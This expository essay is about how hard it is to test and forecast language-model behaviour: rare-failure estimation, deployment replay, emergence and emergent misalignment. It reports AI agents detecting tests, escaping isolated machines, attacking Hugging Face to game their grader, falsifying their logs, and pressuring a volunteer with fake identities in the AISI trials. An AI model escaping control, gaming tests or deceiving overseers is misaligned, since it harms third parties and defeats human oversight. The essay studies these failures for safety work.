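Fixing bugs during testing improves a program, so its past record understates its quality, but reaching the required reliability this way can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after testers had removed one bug, on 0.26 per cent after three and on 0.08 per cent after six. If this trend continued, a program handling ten inputs a second would meet the requirement after testers had removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would show up so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Even for a program that handles only one input a minute, with tests running a thousand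 times faster than real use, finding the last bug would take 42 years.

Engineers can also have several teams write separate versions of a program and compare the outputs. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are unrelated, both fail together on only one input in ten billion. But if both teams misread the same sentence of the specification, and this makes both versions fail on one input in a million, they fail together at least that often. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can show that failures are unrelated at such low rates.

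Later writers have mostly agreed. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends statistical testing, recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. These limits on testing don't apply to a proof like seL4's, which doesn't depend on how many inputs anyone has tried.

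Time is less of an obstacle to testing a language model than to testing a flight computer, because developers can run many copies at once. At a tenth of a second of arithmetic per prompt, a billion prompts would keep one chip busy for about three years, or a thousand chips for a little over a day. Real runs take longer, but a large company could afford them. Marking the answers is harder. Butler and Finelli point out that a tester must check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Nobody can read a billion answers, so developers use another model to mark them. If this grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will raise about 100,000 false alarms. Developers also need a billion prompts that resemble what users will type.

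### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A test that records only passes and failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They measured this probability for a small set of prompts and used the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

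Hydrologists face a similar problem when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They use *extreme-value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in large samples, which shows that the extremes of many different distributions follow one of three general shapes. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these shapes, known as the Gumbel distribution. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. On their assumption, when *n* is large,

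−log(−log *Q*(*n*))

rises in a straight line as log *n* increases. They fitted the line to the ten highest values in the test set and extended it.

Suppose *Q* is 10⁻⁸ for one prompt in ten and 10⁻⁴ for one in a hundred. The exponent has halved while *n* has grown tenfold, so the line predicts that the exponent will halve again with each further tenfold increase. The predicted *Q* is then 10⁻² for one prompt in a thousand and 10⁻¹ for one in ten thousand. A tester who sampled one answer from each of a hundred prompts would almost certainly see no failure, yet among ten thousand prompts the method predicts one that causes a failure about a tenth of the time.

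To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small random subsets to forecast the worst prompt in larger ones. When they forecast 90,000 prompts from 900, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Over all their settings, which included forecasts from as few as 100 prompts, it was that close 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is. The Gumbel method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, was too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 per cent of the time.

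Jones and colleagues also looked at the chance that at least one of many answers is harmful. This can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent.

In most of these experiments, "harmful" meant one particular sentence, whose probability the researchers could compute without sampling. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers, checked them for a key word, and correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test set, because checking larger forecasts would have taken too much computation. They also drew the test prompts and the "real" ones from the same source, so they did not test forecasts against an attacker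 who studies the model's refusals and adjusts the next prompt.

The method also works only if some of the tested prompts come close to causing the failure. If a malicious supplier had hidden a password in a model, as described earlier, the elicitation probability would be near zero on every prompt without the password, however many a tester tried. The tester could then learn nothing from the ten highest values about the prompt that triggers the hidden behavior.

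### Outputs with a probability of one in a billion

Other researchers have tried to estimate the probability of an output that never appears in testing. The usual test case is how often a model ranks a particular token highest when given random inputs of some kind. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes two approaches. In one, *importance sampling*, a program searches for inputs that trigger the output and then corrects for having searched. If the search makes triggers a thousand times more common than by chance, each trigger counts as a thousandth of one. But when the search finds no trigger, the estimate is zero, which is no more informative than a test in which the output never appears.

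The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, uses the numbers that the model computes just before it ranks the tokens. One version splits these numbers into two parts for each input and pairs each first part with every second part. A thousand inputs then give a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare output even though no real input did. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this is not quite true, and that the method therefore tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

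Parulekar and Liu break one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. They score each set of activations by how close it comes to producing the output, keep the highest-scoring sets, and make slightly altered copies that score at least as high. They then repeat the selection among the copies. If one in ten passes each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹, although no stage involves an event rarer than one in ten. The altered copies have to resemble activations that real inputs would produce, which the researchers could only approximate.

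Parulekar and Liu tested the method on transformers with one, two and four layers, for outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it did better than pairing on two of the models and about the same on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, pairing could do better because it tended to overestimate. They conclude that a cautious safety audit may prefer the method that overestimates. In both cases, the event was the model giving a single token the highest score. A harmful answer may be hundreds of tokens long and can be worded in very many ways, and nobody has yet shown that these methods work for such answers in large models.

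### Replaying real conversations

All of these estimates depend on where the test prompts come from. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used real conversations with an existing model, after removing information that identified the users. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about having used a tool. After the release, the researchers measured how often each kind occurred in real use and compared these rates with their predictions.

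They did this for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they fixed their predictions before looking at the results, although they had improved the procedure after the model's release. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour they could compare, the replays were right 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts.

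The replays were less good at predicting exact rates. The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays beat this forecast on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and on average they were no better. But they beat it in 8 of the 11 cases where something had changed, which is mainly when a safety engineer needs a forecast.

The worst error was for what the researchers call *calculator hacking*, in which the model does a sum with its web browser but behaves as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that neither the model nor the users had changed. Most of the error remained, because the replay software differed from the real product. Without those differences, the largest error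 for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Sample size also limits what replay can detect, as the rule of three implies. Before looking at the results, the researchers set a threshold of about 0.003 per cent for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour, which is the rule's bound for 100,000 clean trials. They acknowledge that a replay of one million conversations probably won't reveal a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

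People outside the company usually can't do the same check because, as OpenAI notes, real conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The estimates are still useful for ranking risks, but WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT users, so they may be a poorer guide to other companies' models.

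### When a model recognises a test

Even a large and varied test may mislead if the system behaves differently during tests. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and reduce their pollution only during it, so repeating the test in a laboratory could not have shown how much the cars polluted on the road.

A language model can detect tests without being programmed to, because tests often look different from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. It classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations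 it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that recognises a test when asked may not act on that recognition, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. In tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of the records contained explicit reasoning about being evaluated, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. A monitoring program more often flagged such reasoning as influencing the model's decisions in these tests than in the replays. The program didn't measure how much the model's behaviour changed, and it couldn't detect anything that the model left out of its written reasoning.

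In the replays, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. This is probably the strongest argument for replay, since a conversation that began with a real user contains few signs of a test. The advantage may not last if a new product attracts users with different requests, or if a new model can do things nobody asked the old one to do.

### Users, software and other agents

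A replay also stops after one reply, whereas a real user reads the reply and responds. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That is reassuring for ordinary chat, though less so for a determined attacker who tries one approach after another, or for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, each depending on the last. Theorists have shown that such loops are much harder to verify than single answers, and a test of one step can't show where the loop will end up.

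Agents also use other software. To replay a request to tidy up a company's files, a tester needs files for the agent to work on, but giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could cause the harm that the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the other software's responses. When the second model had only the conversation to work from, a third model that compared the imitation with a real record mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the second model also had a copy of the code, records of earlier responses and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give.

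Tests of single agents also don't show what happens when many agents interact. If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way round some restriction, and they can't communicate, about one will succeed on average. If they can communicate, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one succeeds and tells all the others. Testing the agents one at a time would give the same results in both cases.

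### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Trials of a system can cause the kind of incident they are meant to prevent, as two sets of trials did in the summer of 2026. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to solve a computer-security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

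Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the runs. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, went outside the task. If the runs had been independent, a pilot of twenty would have had about a 99 per cent chance of showing the behaviour at least once. But they were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one long effort by a single agent. The one-in-five rate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

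The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents access to the internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure what the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

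Of the six kinds of limit, the neglect of an available calculation fits this case best. Anyone could see without a simulation that an agent with open internet access could contact real people. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as the models improved. AISI also didn't know how strongly the new models would pursue a task that seemed impossible. Testers could have looked for this on a closed network with imitation websites, although the models might have behaved differently there. AISI doesn't know whether the agents treated the people they contacted as real or as part of an exercise.

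The exact course of the longest episode may have been weakly emergent, because each step depended on how the software and the people involved had responded to the previous one. But AISI only needed to foresee that an agent might act on outsiders to prevent it. It now plans to restrict internet access by default and to monitor each test as it runs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The larger incident happened earlier the same month, while OpenAI was testing several models on difficult computer-security tasks. Many agents worked at once on computers that were supposed to be isolated. They found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation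 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored their tasks worked. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. In their messages, they shared ways to get a passing score without solving the task and assigned work to one another. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their assignment. A few of these withdrew, but others continued.

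The attack also damaged the evidence that a test is meant to produce. In about 7 per cent of the records METR examined, agents had falsified small parts of the account of their actions. A tester counting failures in such records could miss some, but the rule of three assumes that testers notice every failure.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what the company knew before the incident. An agent left its first message for others in a training run on 12 May. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message exchange and others reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity brought down a shared service. OpenAI's security team repaired it and let the tests resume, but the leaders who handled the repair did not know the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face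 breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

The company also knew, or could easily have found out, that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. A list of the unsolved tasks would have shown which agents were likely to keep trying for a very long time, though it would not have predicted an attack on another company.

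Different parts of the incident were therefore hard to predict for different reasons. The agents got out by exploiting previously unreported flaws in other companies' software. Those flaws were unknown before the test, and finding them all would have meant searching an enormous number of possible sequences of actions. OpenAI had tested the isolated computers and considered them sound. The break-in itself resulted from thousands of messages, each of which depended on earlier ones and on random choices of tokens. Small differences may have grown, as they do in chaotic systems, and without running the test, probably nobody could have predicted that Hugging Face would be the target or that the attack would begin on 11 July. These details were plausibly weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

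OpenAI had already seen the broader hazard, agents that communicate and leave their isolated computers, in an earlier run, but the people who needed to know hadn't heard. The accident at Three Mile Island likewise combined an unforeseen sequence of events with a familiar danger. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the incident a major warning shot. Her surprise makes the incident emergent in Chalmers's sense, but the broader hazard could be derived without a simulation.

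Neither undecidability nor strong emergence seems to have played a part. The runs had all ended, and the investigators reconstructed how the attack developed from the agents' messages and reasoning, which came from ordinary forward passes.

The evidence has weaknesses. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though it describes those agents as often unreliable. The team did not examine the earlier warnings, so the account of what OpenAI knew in May and June comes from the company itself.

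After the attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise computer systems during these tasks. It found that the rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. If this is right, the earlier test, which ran without these protections, gives little information about the rate for ordinary users, who have them. But OpenAI's own staff and systems were exposed to the unprotected version.

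The other claim is that the program OpenAI now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It was not monitoring these tests at the time. OpenAI had since used what it learned from the incident to make the program better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the program's success on the old records is weaker evidence that it would detect a new kind of attack.

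## Predicting what training will produce

Developers can test a finished model before they release it, but by then they have already paid for the training run. To predict what a run will produce, they would have to work from the training examples, the starting weights and the rule for adjusting the weights. The finished network's ability to add three-digit numbers, for example, is a macrostate, and in Bedau's terms it is weakly emergent if it can be derived only by carrying out the training. A trial run of the same size would give the answer but cost as much as the real one. Developers therefore rely on cheaper evidence, such as the results of training smaller models and measurements of a large one while it is still learning.

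### Scaling laws

A language model's *loss* is one result of training that is easy to predict. The model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and the loss measures how badly it does this. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Developers average this over a large amount of text.

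The average loss falls regularly as models grow. For a model with *N* weights, it roughly follows the formula

loss = (*N*/*c*)ᵅ

where *c* and α are constants and α is negative. Multiplying the size by ten therefore always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. If the loss falls from 4 to 3.4 between one billion and ten billion weights, the formula predicts about 2.9 for a hundred billion. A developer can fit the constants to a few small models and calculate the loss of a large one before paying for it.

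Similar *scaling laws* hold for the amount of training text and the amount of computation. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the laws fit the measurements over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations. They compare the three quantities to ingredients in a chemical reaction, because a shortage of one limits the benefit of adding more of the others. The loss can't fall for ever, since no model could predict every word that people write.

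Like the pressure in a boiler, the average loss is a coarse feature in which a huge number of small effects even out, so it is a poor guide to any particular thing the model has learned. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic make the same point by comparison with the weather, since the average for a season is easier to predict than the weather on a single day.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

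Ganguli and colleagues used arithmetic as their main example. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher improved similarly on a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25 per cent. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30 per cent, and the version with 280 billion scored 60 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

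Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This is closer to Chalmers's sense of "emergent" than to Bedau's.

Results on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how experts could misjudge why a model fails. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design, later failed the test at 62 billion weights but passed it at 540 billion, so greater size had been enough.

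### The choice of metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability *p*. Accepting only perfect answers gives an expected score of *p*¹⁰, while counting wrong tokens gives an average of 10(1 − *p*) errors per answer.

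| Chance of getting each token right | Share of perfect ten-token answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then shoots up. Small tests exaggerate the effect. With 20 questions, a model whose true score is 3 per cent has a 54 per cent chance of getting none right and appearing to lack the ability completely. Large gaps between model sizes also make a gradual rise look like a leap. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, for example, had no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights.

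They tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict marking but set many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that produced many of the claimed cases. More than 92 per cent of those cases appeared under two ways of marking, an exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first.

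Strict marking is sometimes the right choice, because a payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a ten-step attack on a computer system fails if any step fails. In such cases, a jump in perfect answers is a real jump in danger. But if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, someone who measures *p* in small models can extrapolate it and calculate roughly when the jump will come.

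The calculation works only for abilities that people have thought of measuring. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a model can have whole areas of competence that remain undiscovered until someone types the right prompt.

### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply that the jumps come from how answers are scored. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought scoring couldn't be the whole explanation, since some jumps occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where no answer is partly correct.

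Schaeffer and colleagues used the *Brier score* to remove the jumps in multiple-choice tasks. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* raises a good objection to this metric.

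The example in this 2024 paper compares two models that ignore the question. With four options, a model that always gives the same option 100 per cent scores 0 when that option is right and 2 when it is wrong, or 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25 per cent always scores 0.75. This is half the first model's average, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. A smooth curve under the Brier score can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to tell right options from wrong ones.

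The 2024 paper, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), also concludes that abilities appear when the loss reaches a tipping point, whatever the metric. If so, developers could predict when a known ability will appear, because they can predict the loss. They would still have to learn each ability's tipping point from models that had already passed it.

### Random seeds

Two training runs with the same examples and settings can produce different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A number called the *random seed* determines both. Wolfram's rule arrays also depended on chance, because they were trained by random changes. Most scaling studies trained only one model of each size, so they could not show how much of a jump in performance was due to chance.

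Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that couldn't, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced strict marking with a continuous measure based on the loss. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

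On this account, both sides of the dispute were partly right. Each model either learns the skill or fails to, but the probability of learning it changes smoothly with size. Suppose this probability is 20, 50 and 80 per cent at three successive sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size sees only successes and failures, and the size at which successes begin depends on luck. Forecasting the probability is a rate question about training runs, whereas forecasting whether the next run will succeed is a single-run question that may be impossible to answer without doing the run.

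Training hundreds of large models is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues imitated the process with an existing model of half a billion weights. They randomised its last layers and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with exam questions. When a tenth of the mixture was exam questions, some runs scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the others did at least as well as guessing. A model three times the size learned the format nearly every time. Retraining the last layers involves much less than training a model from scratch, so the results only suggest how the largest models might behave.

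Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities arrive during training. They used language models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each size and saved copies from many points in training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Each model that learned the task did so abruptly, at a time that depended on its seed.

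The researchers traced the jumps to *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that determine how much influence each earlier token has. The relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly just before a jump and focused it on the tokens that mattered just after. When the researchers copied the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the earlier version of the model, most of the ability appeared immediately. This is good evidence about the cause, but it isn't a forecast, because the researchers needed the later model to know which patterns to copy.

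Some abrupt changes during training can be forecast, such as the formation of *induction heads*. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, which lets a model continue patterns in its prompt. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training steps before these heads form. It uses the number of texts in each step and their length, each raised to a power and then multiplied together. The formula fitted well for three different seeds, and the timing hardly varied between them.

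Average performance depends much less on the seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes image classifiers whose test scores differed by more than one percentage point when only the seed changed. To check whether some seeds were really better, the researchers split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 per cent, so nearly all of their advantage had been luck with particular pictures. A developer can therefore be fairly sure of a new run's average score on familiar kinds of input, but much less sure whether it will acquire a skill that only some runs learn.

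### Emergence in complexity science

Complexity scientists use the word "emergence" differently. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a system has emergent properties when it becomes possible to describe and predict it with a few large-scale quantities, ignoring the details. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts the flow of water without following any molecules. Sudden or surprising behaviour is not enough, they argue. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to identify such quantities inside the network and show that they explain its behaviour.

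They list five typical signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present: a new internal organisation as the system grows, an abrupt change of phase like that of freezing water, compressed internal representations, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the ability to use what was learned for one task on others. They also distinguish between systems such as crystals, whose properties arise from many simple, similar parts, and systems that absorb complicated information from outside. Language models are of the second kind, because training adjusts every weight individually, using text that already contains a great deal of knowledge. If training has in effect programmed an ability into a network, they see no reason to call it emergent. The sudden appearance of an ability is not enough to show emergence, since a computer program may also start working suddenly when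 its author adds the last missing line.

They conclude that the evidence for emergent abilities in language models is incomplete. One of the better candidates is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and seems to have formed an internal representation of the board. But other researchers think this representation may be a collection of separate rules of thumb, and there is only weak evidence that the network relies on it. Baherwani and colleagues later found attention patterns that do show a change in internal organisation, but each explains only one narrow skill.

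Emergence in this sense would help safety engineers, because there would be a coarse-grained description of the network, like those that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for cellular automata, that they could use to predict hazards. Emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense is a problem for them, because it means that extrapolation has failed. A developer who is told that a model's abilities are not "really" emergent still does not know whether the next model will have a dangerous one.

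### Emergent misalignment

Training can also produce hazards that nobody was measuring. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. The model then began giving malicious advice and deceiving people on questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the model did not do this after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the model supplied the flaws, not on the flaws alone.

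The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study found misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions selected for their interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6 per cent.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance caused it as well as code. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers without showing it any examples.

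To find the cause, they used a second network to describe GPT-4o's activations as combinations of 2.1 million features, and looked for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. Ten of them strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to text about morally objectionable characters. Increasing its activity in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and reducing it in a misaligned model lessened the misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples also realigned a model that had learned to write insecure code.

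This suggests that the original training had already taught the model to imitate bad characters, and that fine-tuning made it more likely to do so. Other researchers have found that becoming bad in general fits the fine-tuning examples better than becoming bad only at the task, and is a more stable result of training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers identified the internal representation of such characters before they had any misaligned model to study, so that representation couldn't have been a result of the fine-tuning.

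*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises these explanations for relying on subjectively defined changes to a model's internals and on particular datasets. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly affected the result. A few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but once the researchers had removed a superficial difference between the datasets, they could push the model back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

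### Unpredictable or unpredicted?

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) claims that AI safety experts failed to predict it in a pre-registered survey, but this is an anonymous blog post and weak evidence of what experts thought.

People could have predicted the misalignment with a trial run, since fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training. Schreiber and Goldstein needed to adjust the weights only 43 times, using 5,400 examples, and anyone who then asked the model a few general questions might have noticed the effect. The misalignment may be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, since nobody has derived it from a model's weights and the fine-tuning examples alone, but that limit matters little when the system takes little compute to run. People failed to predict the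 effect mainly because they had no reason to ask a model about world domination after teaching it to write bad code.

The first discovery also gave people a rough rule for predicting further cases. Teaching a large model to give covertly bad answers in one field tends to spoil its answers in others. The rule has exceptions. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for cheating on real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of human oversight, but no broad misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. Nobody can yet reliably predict which behaviours will change or by how much.

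Wang and colleagues report that the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before their ordinary tests did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict a model's scores on individual questions from its activations before fine-tuning. However, *An Emergent Mirage* tracked how the weights changed during fine-tuning and found no signal that consistently preceded the change in behaviour. In the most encouraging results, the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

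Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment tends to appear late. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, this copy had already learned at least 90 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code. Stopping early would have prevented the misalignment with little loss of skill. But to know when to stop, a developer has to test for misalignment throughout training, which nobody would have done before 2025.

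### Grokking

A network can also change abruptly long after it seems to have finished learning. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, in which numbers start again at 0 after 96. It got nearly all its training examples right within about a thousand steps, but took close to a million to do as well on examples it hadn't seen. They called this *grokking*. A developer who stopped the run after ten thousand steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

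In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a network that had grokked addition modulo 113. It treated each number as an angle and added the angles with formulas such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Knowing this, the researchers measured how well the angle method alone would have performed in earlier copies of the network. Its performance had been improving steadily before the network's answers to new examples got better. The memorised answers had masked this improvement, and the visible jump came when training removed them.

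The jump was therefore unpredicted, but someone with the right measure could have predicted it. Nanda and colleagues found their measure by studying a network that had already grokked. It would help with another network that learns addition, but much less with one learning something nobody understands. Training on a few thousand arithmetic examples is also very different from training a large language model.

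### Small models as stand-ins

A model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth of the text, needs about a hundredth of the computation. Small models are therefore the obvious way to predict what a large one will be like. They predict its average loss very well, but its particular abilities and hazards less well. Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that studying harms in small models might not show what happens in large ones.

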